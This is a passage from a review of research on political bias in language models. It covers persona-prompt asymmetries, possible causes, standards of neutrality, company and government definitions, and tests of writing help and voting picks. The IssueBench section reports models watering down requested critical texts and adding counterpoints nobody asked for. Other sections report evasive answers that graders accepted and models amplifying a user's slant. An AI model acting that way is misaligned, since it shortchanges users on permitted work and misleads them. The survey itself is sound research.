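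Real models are far more consistent than that, but their consistency varies by condition. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their main conditions, the typical standard deviation of a question's distance score was 0.011 under the progressive cue, 0.020 by default and 0.034 under the conservative cue. Random noise doesn't bias the average asymmetry, but it makes any single estimate less certain. Researchers should base the number of repetitions on the noisiest condition, which will usually be the conservative one if this pattern holds elsewhere.

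Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among possible tokens. At zero the model always picks the most likely one, which makes repeated answers nearly identical but doesn't remove the model's uncertainty. Debevc and colleagues found that at low temperatures this uncertainty showed up as greater sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, particularly in the Qwen models. Higher temperatures brought the personas' positions closer together, which would normally shrink both shifts. But Bućan and colleagues found that the hardline authoritarian persona moved DeepSeek slightly further at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0.1 (45.8 points against 41.2). Researchers can avoid choosing a temperature by recording the probability of each option. If those probabilities aren't available, they can repeat each question at the temperature that ordinary users get.

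More repetitions make the average more precise, but they also make p-values nearly useless. If shifts vary between personas with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 200,000 personas has a standard error of 1/√200,000, or about 0.002 points. A shift of 0.01 points on a 20-point scale would have a p-value below 0.00001, although it is far too small to matter.

Bernardelle and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes and directions of paired changes. With 200,000 pairs, its z-score can't exceed about 387.3. Qwen2.5-72B reached that limit with a social shift of 2.35 points under the left label, and Llama-3.1-70B reached it with a shift of 7.18 points under the right label, so the z-scores don't reflect that the second shift was about three times as large.

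A small p-value is also limited evidence, because all 200,000 personas answered the same 62 statements and the main runs used one wording of the instructions. Adding personas therefore can't show whether the result would hold with new statements or a different wording. In the experiments of Debevc and colleagues, changing only the language of the test often moved positions by 0.5 to 0.8 points. A researcher who wants to generalise should treat statements, wordings and models as the samples, because those are what another study would change.

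### A compact design

The following design would control for these errors at a manageable cost:

1. **Conditions.** Use eight: a default run, a non-political persona as long as the political ones, and three pairs of political personas. The pairs are "liberal" and "conservative", "extremely liberal" and "extremely conservative", and "Democrat" and "Republican". Ask every persona to place itself on the seven-point scale, and compare the results with those of people who accept the label.
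2. **Statements.** Choose 40 statements that real members of each group have answered recently, and write a reversed version of each. Mark the factual and offensive ones before the experiment starts.
3. **Format.** Ask each statement with the options in both orders and with three wordings of the instructions. Offer a neutral option, and use the same reasoning mode throughout.
4. **Repetition.** Collect five answers to each version at the model's usual temperature.
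5. **Missing answers.** Record refusals separately from neutral answers and report both for every condition. Calculate the asymmetry again with the missing answers set to each end of the scale.
6. **Open answers.** Put 20 of the statements as open questions in every condition, and have people score the replies without knowing which persona produced them.
7. **Analysis.** Calculate the asymmetry for each pair of labels separately, along with the acquiescence score for each condition. Estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole statements and wordings, not individual answers.

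This requires 8 × 80 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 19,200 answers per model, not counting the open questions and self-placements. Testing three models would require 57,600, slightly fewer than the 63,700 that Bućan and colleagues collected. If the budget allows more, it is better to add statements and wordings than repetitions.

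## Why the two personas move a model by different amounts

Published results suggest four possible causes of the larger conservative shift:

- Starting position: the default answers already lie close to the progressive persona's, so the conservative persona has further to go.
- Training text: models learn from more progressive writing than conservative writing, or from more varied progressive writing, or they learn about conservatives mostly from outsiders.
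- Post-training: training for helpfulness and harmlessness favours answers that progressives also tend to give.
- Contradiction: a model follows a strong instruction more readily when it conflicts with the default.

These four explanations could all be true. Training text and post-training could each explain why the default leans left, and a left-leaning default then makes the shifts unequal. Contradiction and learning a caricature of conservatives would each move the answers past the conservative position.

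### The starting position

If the starting position explains the asymmetry, each persona should bring every model to roughly the same score, wherever the model starts. Bućan and colleagues found something close to this. Across their twelve personas and the default run, the choice of persona explained 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% on the axis from progress to tradition. The choice of model explained less than 3% on either axis, and particular pairings of model and persona explained another 8% and 5%, respectively. Personas explained so much partly because the researchers wrote them to cover the political range. That design did not guarantee the small share for models, which would have been larger if a model had stayed near its default under every persona.

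In the earlier worked example, with persona scores of 1.5 and 4.0, a default of 2.0 made the conservative shift four times as large as the progressive one. On this account, a default of 3.5 with the same persona scores would make the progressive shift four times as large as the conservative one (2.0 against 0.5).

A model's starting position is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Blandfort and colleagues found that opposing cues often had unequal effects even when the model's default was centred, though few of those cues were political. The starting position also can't explain why conservative personas often match real conservatives less closely than progressive personas match real progressives.

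### What a one-sentence persona does inside a model

Kozlowski and colleagues measured how their one-line liberal Democrat and conservative Republican personas change a model's internal activity. They tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

A model represents text as lists of numbers, with 4,096 numbers per list in Llama 3.1 8B. Each list works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and words with related meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. To find the direction for a contrast such as good versus bad, the researchers took ten pairs of opposite words, subtracted one word's arrow from the other's in each pair, and averaged the ten differences. They built 33 of these directions, called semantic axes, including liberal–conservative, strong–weak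 and us–them, and rebuilt them under each persona.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree in direction. For arrows a and b, it is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the value for the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes is positive, moving toward "liberal" in the model's internal space also means moving toward "good".

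The researchers placed 9,493 common words on these two axes. The table shows how strongly a word's position toward "liberal" correlated with its position toward "good". The last two columns give the change from each of the study's two baselines.

| Condition | Correlation | Change from empty instruction | Change from "helpful AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty instruction | 0.02 | – | – |
| "Helpful AI assistant" | 0.21 | – | – |
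| Liberal persona | 0.75 | +0.73 | +0.54 |
| Conservative persona | −0.79 | −0.81 | −1.00 |

The two personas have nearly equal and opposite effects when measured from the empty instruction. When measured from the assistant baseline, the conservative change is almost twice as large as the progressive one. The persona results are the same in both comparisons, and only the starting point differs. The ratio is approximate because equal differences in correlation don't necessarily represent equal changes in how closely the answers are related.

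The axes themselves moved in a similar way. With an empty instruction, the cosines between "liberal" and the five words "us", "good", "successful", "strong" and "wise" were between −0.03 and 0.10. They rose to between 0.37 and 0.52 under the liberal persona and fell to between −0.37 and −0.48 under the conservative one.

To compare models, Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the cosines between all 528 pairs of axes under each persona and subtracted the conservative values from the liberal ones. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models, so the personas reorganised all eight models in much the same way. The researchers then trained simpler word models on 69 million tokens of news, podcasts and campaign emails from each side. The differences between the liberal and conservative word models had an average correlation of 0.64 with those in the language models.

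That match is evidence against the idea that models learned about conservatives only from outsiders' descriptions, because the conservative text came from conservative outlets and campaigns. The evidence isn't decisive, because each difference combines both personas, and a close match on the liberal side could hide a poorer one on the conservative side. Subtracting one persona's answers from the other's also removes the model's default answers, so neither correlation can show which persona moved the model further.

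The researchers also tested how Llama 3.1 8B responded to 360 contested factual claims and 300 contested actions, half associated with liberals and half with conservatives. By default, the model tended to endorse the liberal positions and challenge the conservative ones, so the liberal persona had less room to change its answers. Under the conservative persona, the model still rarely took some conservative positions, such as denying climate change.

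The same pattern appeared in the model's internal activity. A classifier trained on uncontroversial statements used that activity to estimate whether the model represented a claim as true. For the liberal factual claims, the median estimate was 86% by default, 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative one. Because the default was already 86%, the liberal persona could have raised the estimate by at most 14 points. A model can therefore start near the liberal end on specific claims even if it has almost no built-in link between the words "liberal" and "good".

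### The balance of training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of the open models OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

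| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

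The real imbalance may be larger, because in validation tests the sorting method missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

The researchers then compared the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. They scored the text on each issue by the balance between supporting and opposing documents. They measured the models' positions with 239 statements from European voting quizzes, collecting 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and sampling repeatedly. The positions in the text and the answers had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 for OLMo 3 before any post-training.

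Ceron and colleagues note that a correlation doesn't establish that the text caused the answers. The positions in the four pre-training datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Each correlation is also based on only eight issues. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on different mixes of political text.

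Document counts are also a poor measure of how varied each side's writing is, or of how much of what models learn about conservatives comes from their opponents. If much of it does, that would fit earlier findings that models caricature conservatives, but those findings are not a test of this explanation.

### Base models and their tuned versions

If post-training causes the left lean, base models, which have had only pre-training, should start nearer the centre than their tuned versions.

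They did in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, where researchers gave both versions of three models policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters. On the resulting scale, negative scores are closer to Democrats. The base models mostly scored near the centre, although Llama 3.1 70B was already at −1.73 on the 2022 questions. All three tuned versions moved left:

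| Model | Leftward move, 2022 questions | Leftward move, 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

On the 2022 questions, the tuned versions scored about −2.75, close to the −3.06 average of voters who call themselves strong Democrats.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in free-text answers from older Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. They combined 89 political statements with 30 variations in wording and collected three answers to each combination from 11 models. The base models scored near zero overall, while the tuned versions leaned left in all three families.

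A base model's central score doesn't necessarily indicate moderate views, because base models are poor at answering questions and erratic answers average out near the centre. Faulborn and colleagues found that one Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing with one wording and strongly right-wing with another. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* excluded a Mistral base model because it always chose the first option. The three base models it kept gave mostly the same answers when the options were reversed, which rules out that habit but not a tendency to support most proposals.

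These results differ from those of Ceron and colleagues, who found a left lean in base models too. Both findings could hold if pre-training supplies a weak lean that post-training makes stronger and more consistent. OLMo 3 fits this explanation, since its positions pointed in the same direction before and after post-training and differed mainly in strength. Its instruction examples could explain that change without rules about harmlessness, because they had the most left-leaning balance of any dataset in the study.

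None of these comparisons included progressive and conservative personas. They are evidence that post-training affects a model's default answers, but they don't show that the asymmetry between personas is larger in tuned models than in base models. Kang and colleagues did give partisan personas to five base models, and the Republican personas were less accurate than the Democratic ones. Models can therefore imitate Republicans less well than Democrats without instruction tuning, but that experiment measured how closely the answers matched those of real people, not how far they shifted from a default run.

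Post-training could also reduce the asymmetry. It enlarges the conservative shift by moving the model's default answers left, but it would shrink that shift if it also stopped the model from giving conservative answers under the conservative persona. Llama's tendency to avoid denying climate change under that persona could be an example, although pre-training could also be the cause.

### Whether alignment must produce a left lean

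Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. The argument has three main steps:

1. Training for harmlessness discourages hate speech, harassment and exclusion. These aims reflect concerns about harm and fairness that are central to progressive morality.
2. Training for honesty makes a model follow scientific evidence and expert consensus. This puts it at odds with claims that are more common on the far right, such as denials of climate change or of vaccines' effectiveness.
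3. Developers' guidelines don't include the values that conservatives emphasise more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Hagendorff concludes that calling the result a "bias" is a mistake, and that trying to remove it would make models less harmless and less honest. The base-model comparisons fit this account, and Hagendorff cites Faulborn and colleagues to support it. The main evidence about honesty is a study by Fulay and colleagues (2024), in which pushing models to be more truthful on factual questions made them lean further left.

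The third step undermines the claim that left-leaning answers are inevitable. Developers could write guidelines that give weight to loyalty or tradition, as Hagendorff acknowledges when describing what a right-wing alignment might look like. So the argument shows at most that current guidelines favour left-leaning answers.

The word "harmless" also doesn't settle most political disputes. A supporter of longer prison sentences can point to harm to victims, and an opponent can point to harm to prisoners and their families. Real conservatives, too, rate care as highly relevant to morality. To get from harm avoidance to a left-wing position, a developer has to decide which harms count and how much.

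Honesty has a similar limit, because it rules out false claims about vaccines but doesn't determine how much tax a country should collect. Hagendorff's factual examples also all favour the left. Showing that honesty favours the left in general would require a broad survey of disputed facts, including any on which the left rejects the evidence.

There are also counterexamples to "must". GPT-4 had been through alignment training, yet Faulborn and colleagues placed it near the centre. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models writing tasks on 107 proposals before the Swedish election. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. Hagendorff, whose article treats real neutrality as indifference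 to harm, could reply that such models are too neutral to be fully aligned. But that reply comes close to defining alignment to include a left lean, and under that definition no evidence could count against the claim.

Even if the argument were sound, it would explain only the model's default position. If that default leans left, a conservative persona could produce a larger shift because the model starts further from conservative answers. That larger shift wouldn't show that the model portrays conservatives badly or responds to them more strongly.

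### Whether contradiction makes an instruction stronger

Bernardelle and colleagues provide the best evidence for this idea. They suggest that larger models can respond more strongly to political labels, especially when the label moves them away from their default. The effect of the right-authoritarian label grew more with model size in absolute terms, but not proportionally. The table compares small and large models from the same family on the social axis.

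| Family | Shift under left-libertarian label | Shift under right-authoritarian label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 0.95 to 1.90 (2.0 times) | 3.71 to 7.18 (1.9 times) |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 0.40 to 2.35 (5.9 times) | 1.36 to 6.88 (5.1 times) |

The larger models followed both labels more strongly, by about the same factor for each. This suggests that larger models are more responsive in general, rather than especially sensitive to instructions that oppose their default. The evidence is limited because it covers only two model families, and post-training may differ between sizes.

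The authoritarian-left persona is a more direct problem for the idea. An instruction to be authoritarian contradicts the libertarian default whatever economic position it is paired with, yet Debevc and colleagues found that it changed social answers much less when paired with left-wing economics than with right-wing economics.

In an experiment by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4o gave near-default answers as both a Democrat and a Republican, which also counts against this explanation. If the model responded more strongly to the contradicting identity, its answers should have shifted toward the Republican side.

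The audit by Bućan and colleagues gives mixed support. The persona that contradicted the model's default ended closer to its extreme on government authority but not on economics.

### Models with a right-leaning default

Testing a model that leans right by default would help show whether the starting position causes the asymmetry. If it does, the progressive persona should shift that model's answers more. If the conservative persona still shifts them more, the cause would have to be something about conservative instructions or how the model represents conservatives.

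Grok is the obvious candidate for a model with a conservative default, but its default isn't reliably conservative. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some evaluations placing Grok in the left-leaning majority and another identifying it as the only right-leaning model of eight. On *PoliticsBench*, its average is slightly right of centre, but its scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 30.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Grok models were the most conservative on average, but every model tested was on the Democratic side on the voter questions.

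Grok's political lean also depends on the topic. Bruinsma and colleagues found that Grok 4.3 differed most from the other models on subjects such as migration, crime and gender. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), the same version leaned toward urgent climate action and toward Ukraine, much as GPT-5.4 mini did, so Grok should not be treated as conservative on every question.

No published study appears to compare progressive and conservative personas on a model with a clearly right-leaning default. Bućan and colleagues come closest, because they tested Grok 4.3 and one of their seven models started outside the left-progressive quarter. Their averages across models can't show whether the asymmetry reversed in any one model, but other researchers can check this in the released data.

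Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found the reverse asymmetry, as the starting position predicts, since their models' default answers looked conservative on three of the five moral foundations. This isn't a clean test, because acquiescence may have produced that default.

Researchers could build a suitable model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected text. Debevc and colleagues cite Feng and others (2023) and Rozado (2024), who used this method to steer models toward particular political positions. A study could fine-tune one copy of a model on progressive text and another on conservative text, then give both copies the same personas. The tuning might also change how well each copy portrays the two sides, so the researchers would need to compare the persona answers with those of real people.

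An easier test would use individual issues, since models that lean left overall can still take conservative positions on some of them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports that Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. If the starting position matters most, a progressive persona should move Mistral Large further on policing, and a conservative persona further on healthcare.

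A reversal wouldn't by itself distinguish the effect of the starting position from the effect of contradiction, because both predict a larger progressive shift from a conservative default. The model's scores under the progressive persona would distinguish them. These should be about the same from either default if only the starting position matters, but more progressive from a conservative default if contradiction adds to the shift.

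The table sets the predictions beside the results so far.

| Cause | What it predicts | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Persona scores stay similar when the default changes; a right-leaning default reverses the asymmetry | Bućan and colleagues found that personas mattered far more than models; Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found a reversal, but with a doubtful default; a clean test appears to be missing |
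| Training text | Base models already lean left; if models learn about conservatives from outsiders, conservative personas are less accurate | Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning text and a matching lean in base models, but not a causal link; the match with partisan text that Kozlowski and colleagues found counts against learning only from outsiders |
| Post-training | Tuned models lean further left than base models and have a larger asymmetry | Two studies support the first prediction; neither tested political personas on both versions |
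| Contradiction | The persona that opposes the default reaches a more extreme score than distance alone would explain | Mixed, with the authoritarian-left persona and GPT-4o's response to a double identity as evidence against it |

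## When an asymmetry is evidence of bias

We can know what causes an unequal shift without knowing whether the shift is a fault. A person who calls a model biased may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What an unequal persona shift contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The default answers aren't neutral | The default score and an outside standard of neutrality | The default score, but no outside standard |
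| The model portrays one group less accurately than the other | Real members' answers to the same questions | Nothing without those answers |
| The model refuses or waters down one side's requests more often | A comparison of refusals, caveats and quality across mirrored requests | Very little, because forced choice rules out refusals and caveats |
| Users with different politics get answers of different slant or quality | The same request from different users | Nothing, because a persona prompt doesn't describe the user |

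The asymmetry can mislead even about the default. An exaggerated conservative persona can make a central default look left-leaning, and inaccurate personas can also hide a real lean. In the earlier worked example, real progressives average 1.6 and real conservatives 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the midpoint between them is 2.5. Suppose a model's default is 2.0, half a point left of that midpoint, and its personas score 1.0 and 3.0. Each persona is 1.0 point from the default, so there is no asymmetry even though the default leans left. The equal shifts also hide that the progressive persona is 0.6 points too extreme and the conservative persona 0.4 points too mild.

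A large conservative shift is slight evidence against the claim that a model resists conservative requests, because the model did what the prompt asked. Asker-cue experiments come closer to testing whether different users get different answers. But they mostly measure slant, and a multiple-choice answer can't show whether one user got a more careful or more complete reply than another.

### Standards of neutrality

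A researcher who calls a default slanted has to decide what an unslanted one would look like. One standard is the midpoint between the parties, which is easy to calculate from survey data. But it moves whenever a party does, and it has no obvious meaning in a country with eight parties. Another standard is that the model's answers should match the population, so if 60% of the public supports a policy, about 60% of the answers should too. A user who asks only once gets a single answer, which can't meet that standard.

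Equal treatment of mirrored requests requires a model, when asked, to put as much effort into arguing for gun control as into arguing against it. It does not set a target for the model's default answers. Accuracy requires a model to follow the evidence on factual matters, whichever side that favours, but it gives no guidance on disputes about values.

These standards conflict on the death penalty. In Schaul's (2026) tests for The Washington Post, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek argued against it. Most Americans have supported it for decades, according to Gallup polls that Schaul cites, so those answers fail the population standard. They also fail the party-midpoint standard, because in the voter data that *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses, Democrats split almost evenly and Republicans are more favourable, which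 puts the midpoint on the side of support. A model that always gave both sides equal space would come closer to public opinion but would still understate public support. Yet any of these models would pass the mirrored-request standard if it wrote equally good essays for and against the death penalty when asked. Accuracy limits what a model can claim about costs or wrongful convictions, but it can't determine whether a state should execute murderers.

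Some researchers ask readers to judge slant instead. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. The raters placed Grok furthest left, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, an article by one of the study's researchers. In Brookings' quiz-based audit, Grok was the only chatbot that had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted, and it had moved right. The two studies used different model versions and questions, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a quiz score as a measure of how people will perceive a model's prose.

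### How companies and the US government define bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) doesn't place models on a political scale. It defines bias as five kinds of behaviour:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond correcting facts;
- taking up the user's slant and amplifying it;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one;
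- declining a political question without a valid reason.

The evaluation has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The standard is that a model should be equally objective whatever the slant of the prompt. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

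OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. Charged prompts reduced objectivity more, and charged liberal prompts did so more than charged conservative ones. This reverses the usual survey asymmetry, but the results are compatible because surveys measure how far answers move left or right, whereas OpenAI's score rises with any loss of objectivity, including when a model scolds the user.

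OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total number of responses includes those about recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were political, almost 1% of the political responses could show signs of bias and the estimate would still hold.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether models treat mirrored requests equally. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays, funny stories or reviews of the evidence. A grading model rates whether both responses in a pair have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and separately records refusals and mentions of opposing views. In the first published comparison, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1,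 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

Later Claude models scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Its refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests for the model to try to persuade the user.

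In October, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site ran its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts on two of those models, with a judge from another company. The judge found 34 to 36 pairs even-handed. This is a weak check because there were so few pairs. By a standard approximation, 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%.

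The choice of grader matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* traces some of the disagreement to responses that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked, which GPT-5 sometimes graded as even-handed. Such evasion is one way to water down a request, so a grader that accepts it could miss what the test is meant to find.

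Every prompt in Anthropic's test comes from one political side or the other. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still lean consistently to one side on neutral questions. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures might give quite different results and that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

The US government's definition depends partly on what developers intend. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful on factual matters and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation,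 such as system cards and acceptable-use policies.

The order has no numerical test, and an unintended left lean wouldn't clearly breach its rule against intentional partisanship. It has still put pressure on companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness work as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Brookings warned that pressure to make models more conservative to please officials would itself undermine trust.

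All three definitions allow a model to take a side when the user asks it to. A model told to answer as a conservative therefore does nothing wrong under any of them, however far its answers move. But a user who only mentions being a conservative (an asker cue) hasn't asked for conservative answers, and a model that amplified the user's views would meet OpenAI's description of bias.

### Whether surveys predict ordinary use

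Few people give a chatbot a political questionnaire. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) objects that such tests may be badly calibrated and that their fixed answers don't resemble real conversations. Rozado therefore combined four methods, one of which compares models' wording with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. OpenAI makes a similar objection to the Political Compass Test.

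#### Writing requests

*IssueBench* tests chatbots on writing help, which is a common use of them. Röttger and colleagues took 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations. They combined every issue with 1,000 of the templates, in neutral, positive and negative versions, and gave the resulting 636,000 prompts to eight models available in late 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each response on a five-step scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical.

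When the request was neutral, every model had a majority stance on at least 70% of the issues, counting neutrality as a stance. GPT-4o-mini was almost always balanced on the ethics of abortion but wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions. On 20 issues, the researchers could compare the texts with the views of US voters on iSideWith, a political quiz site. The models were closer to Democrats on 17. On a scale from −1 to 1, they were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The voters were volunteers and the set of issues was small, but the left lean found in surveys also appeared in essays and blog posts.

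GPT-4o-mini mostly complied with requests for critical texts on 197 of the 212 issues and with requests for favourable texts on 167. Some of its failures to write favourably are unsurprising, because 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies. But the more often its neutral texts on an issue were purely favourable, the less often it wrote a purely critical text on request (r = −0.65). Instead, it more often included points for the other side that the user hadn't asked for.

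Röttger and colleagues' result is evidence that models water down their responses to requests that oppose their defaults. A user who wants a case against gender-inclusive language would probably get more caveats than one who wants a case for it. The researchers didn't sort the requests by party, so they didn't measure how often this happens to conservatives overall. Persona surveys can miss watered-down responses, because a text can move far from the default and still stop short of what the user asked for.

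Bruinsma and colleagues translated 77 of the templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 policy proposals, mostly from voting quizzes. Six models produced about 148,000 texts. When told which side to take, the models complied with 83% to 93% of requests for favourable texts and 97% to 99% of requests for critical ones. The study's press release, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), reports that the default texts were usually near the middle of Swedish politics.

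The study's design makes that conclusion less secure. One of the neutral requests was for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites a favourable text. No model wrote mainly critical texts on any proposal in response to the neutral requests. On a scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. This pattern resembles acquiescence in surveys, where respondents tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

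The distances to the parties are also hard to interpret. Bruinsma and colleagues coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a balanced text, which scores 0, is one or two points from every party. OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Its distances to the eight parties, which range from 1.52 to 1.78, must therefore partly reflect how strongly each party answered the quizzes. The lack of significant differences between these distances is weak evidence of neutrality.

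Individual issues are more informative. Grok opposed the third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), so it leaned conservative whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It also supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged close to zero. Across all the issues, Grok was about equally close to the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, so an overall score would not show its conservative positions on migration and gender.

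#### Short answers to political questions

Schaul used questions from the same research project as the Stanford study and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Google's Gemini gave arguments from both sides in more than 90% of its answers, even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest, and it isn't obvious that Gemini's answer was better.

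The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave entirely left-leaning ones more often.

Google and OpenAI told the Post they couldn't reproduce its results. Anthropic replied that the test doesn't reflect typical use and that Claude usually has more room for context. The length limit probably made one-sided answers more common, but it can't fully explain them, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words.

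Gemini, Grok and Claude scored within three percentage points of one another on Anthropic's evaluation of mirrored requests in 2025, but their default answers differed greatly in the Post's test. Although the comparison is loose because the model versions had changed, it is still a reason to measure default answers and mirrored requests separately.

#### Forced choices between candidates

In October 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. Local politics made little difference to GPT's picks: it chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican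 districts.

OpenAI replied that the study used a developer interface and a prompt that required a recommendation, so it "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. The consumer versions of both chatbots did refuse to choose in the study, so the reply is correct about what most users see, but it doesn't rule out a lean in the model. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, argues that the preference could still affect answers to less direct questions, such as which election issues matter most.

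A follow-up without internet search suggests that GPT's Democratic lean and Grok's Republican lean have different sources. In 30 races, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined the other five times. Grok declined 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three. Grok's Republican lean therefore seems to have come mainly from what it searched for and found, and a survey run without search would have missed it. The sample is small, and the researchers couldn't read the text that Grok's interface added to each request.

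#### Real users' accounts

None of these tests used real people's accounts, in which a chatbot can draw on earlier conversations. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last four days before the November midterms, a browser extension submitted questions about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news through each person's account. It submitted each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off.

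Asking twice let the researchers subtract the ordinary variation between two answers to the same question. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers used memory. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. That is less than 0.1 points on the judges' scale, based on the researchers' conversion of a similar figure. The change came mostly from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

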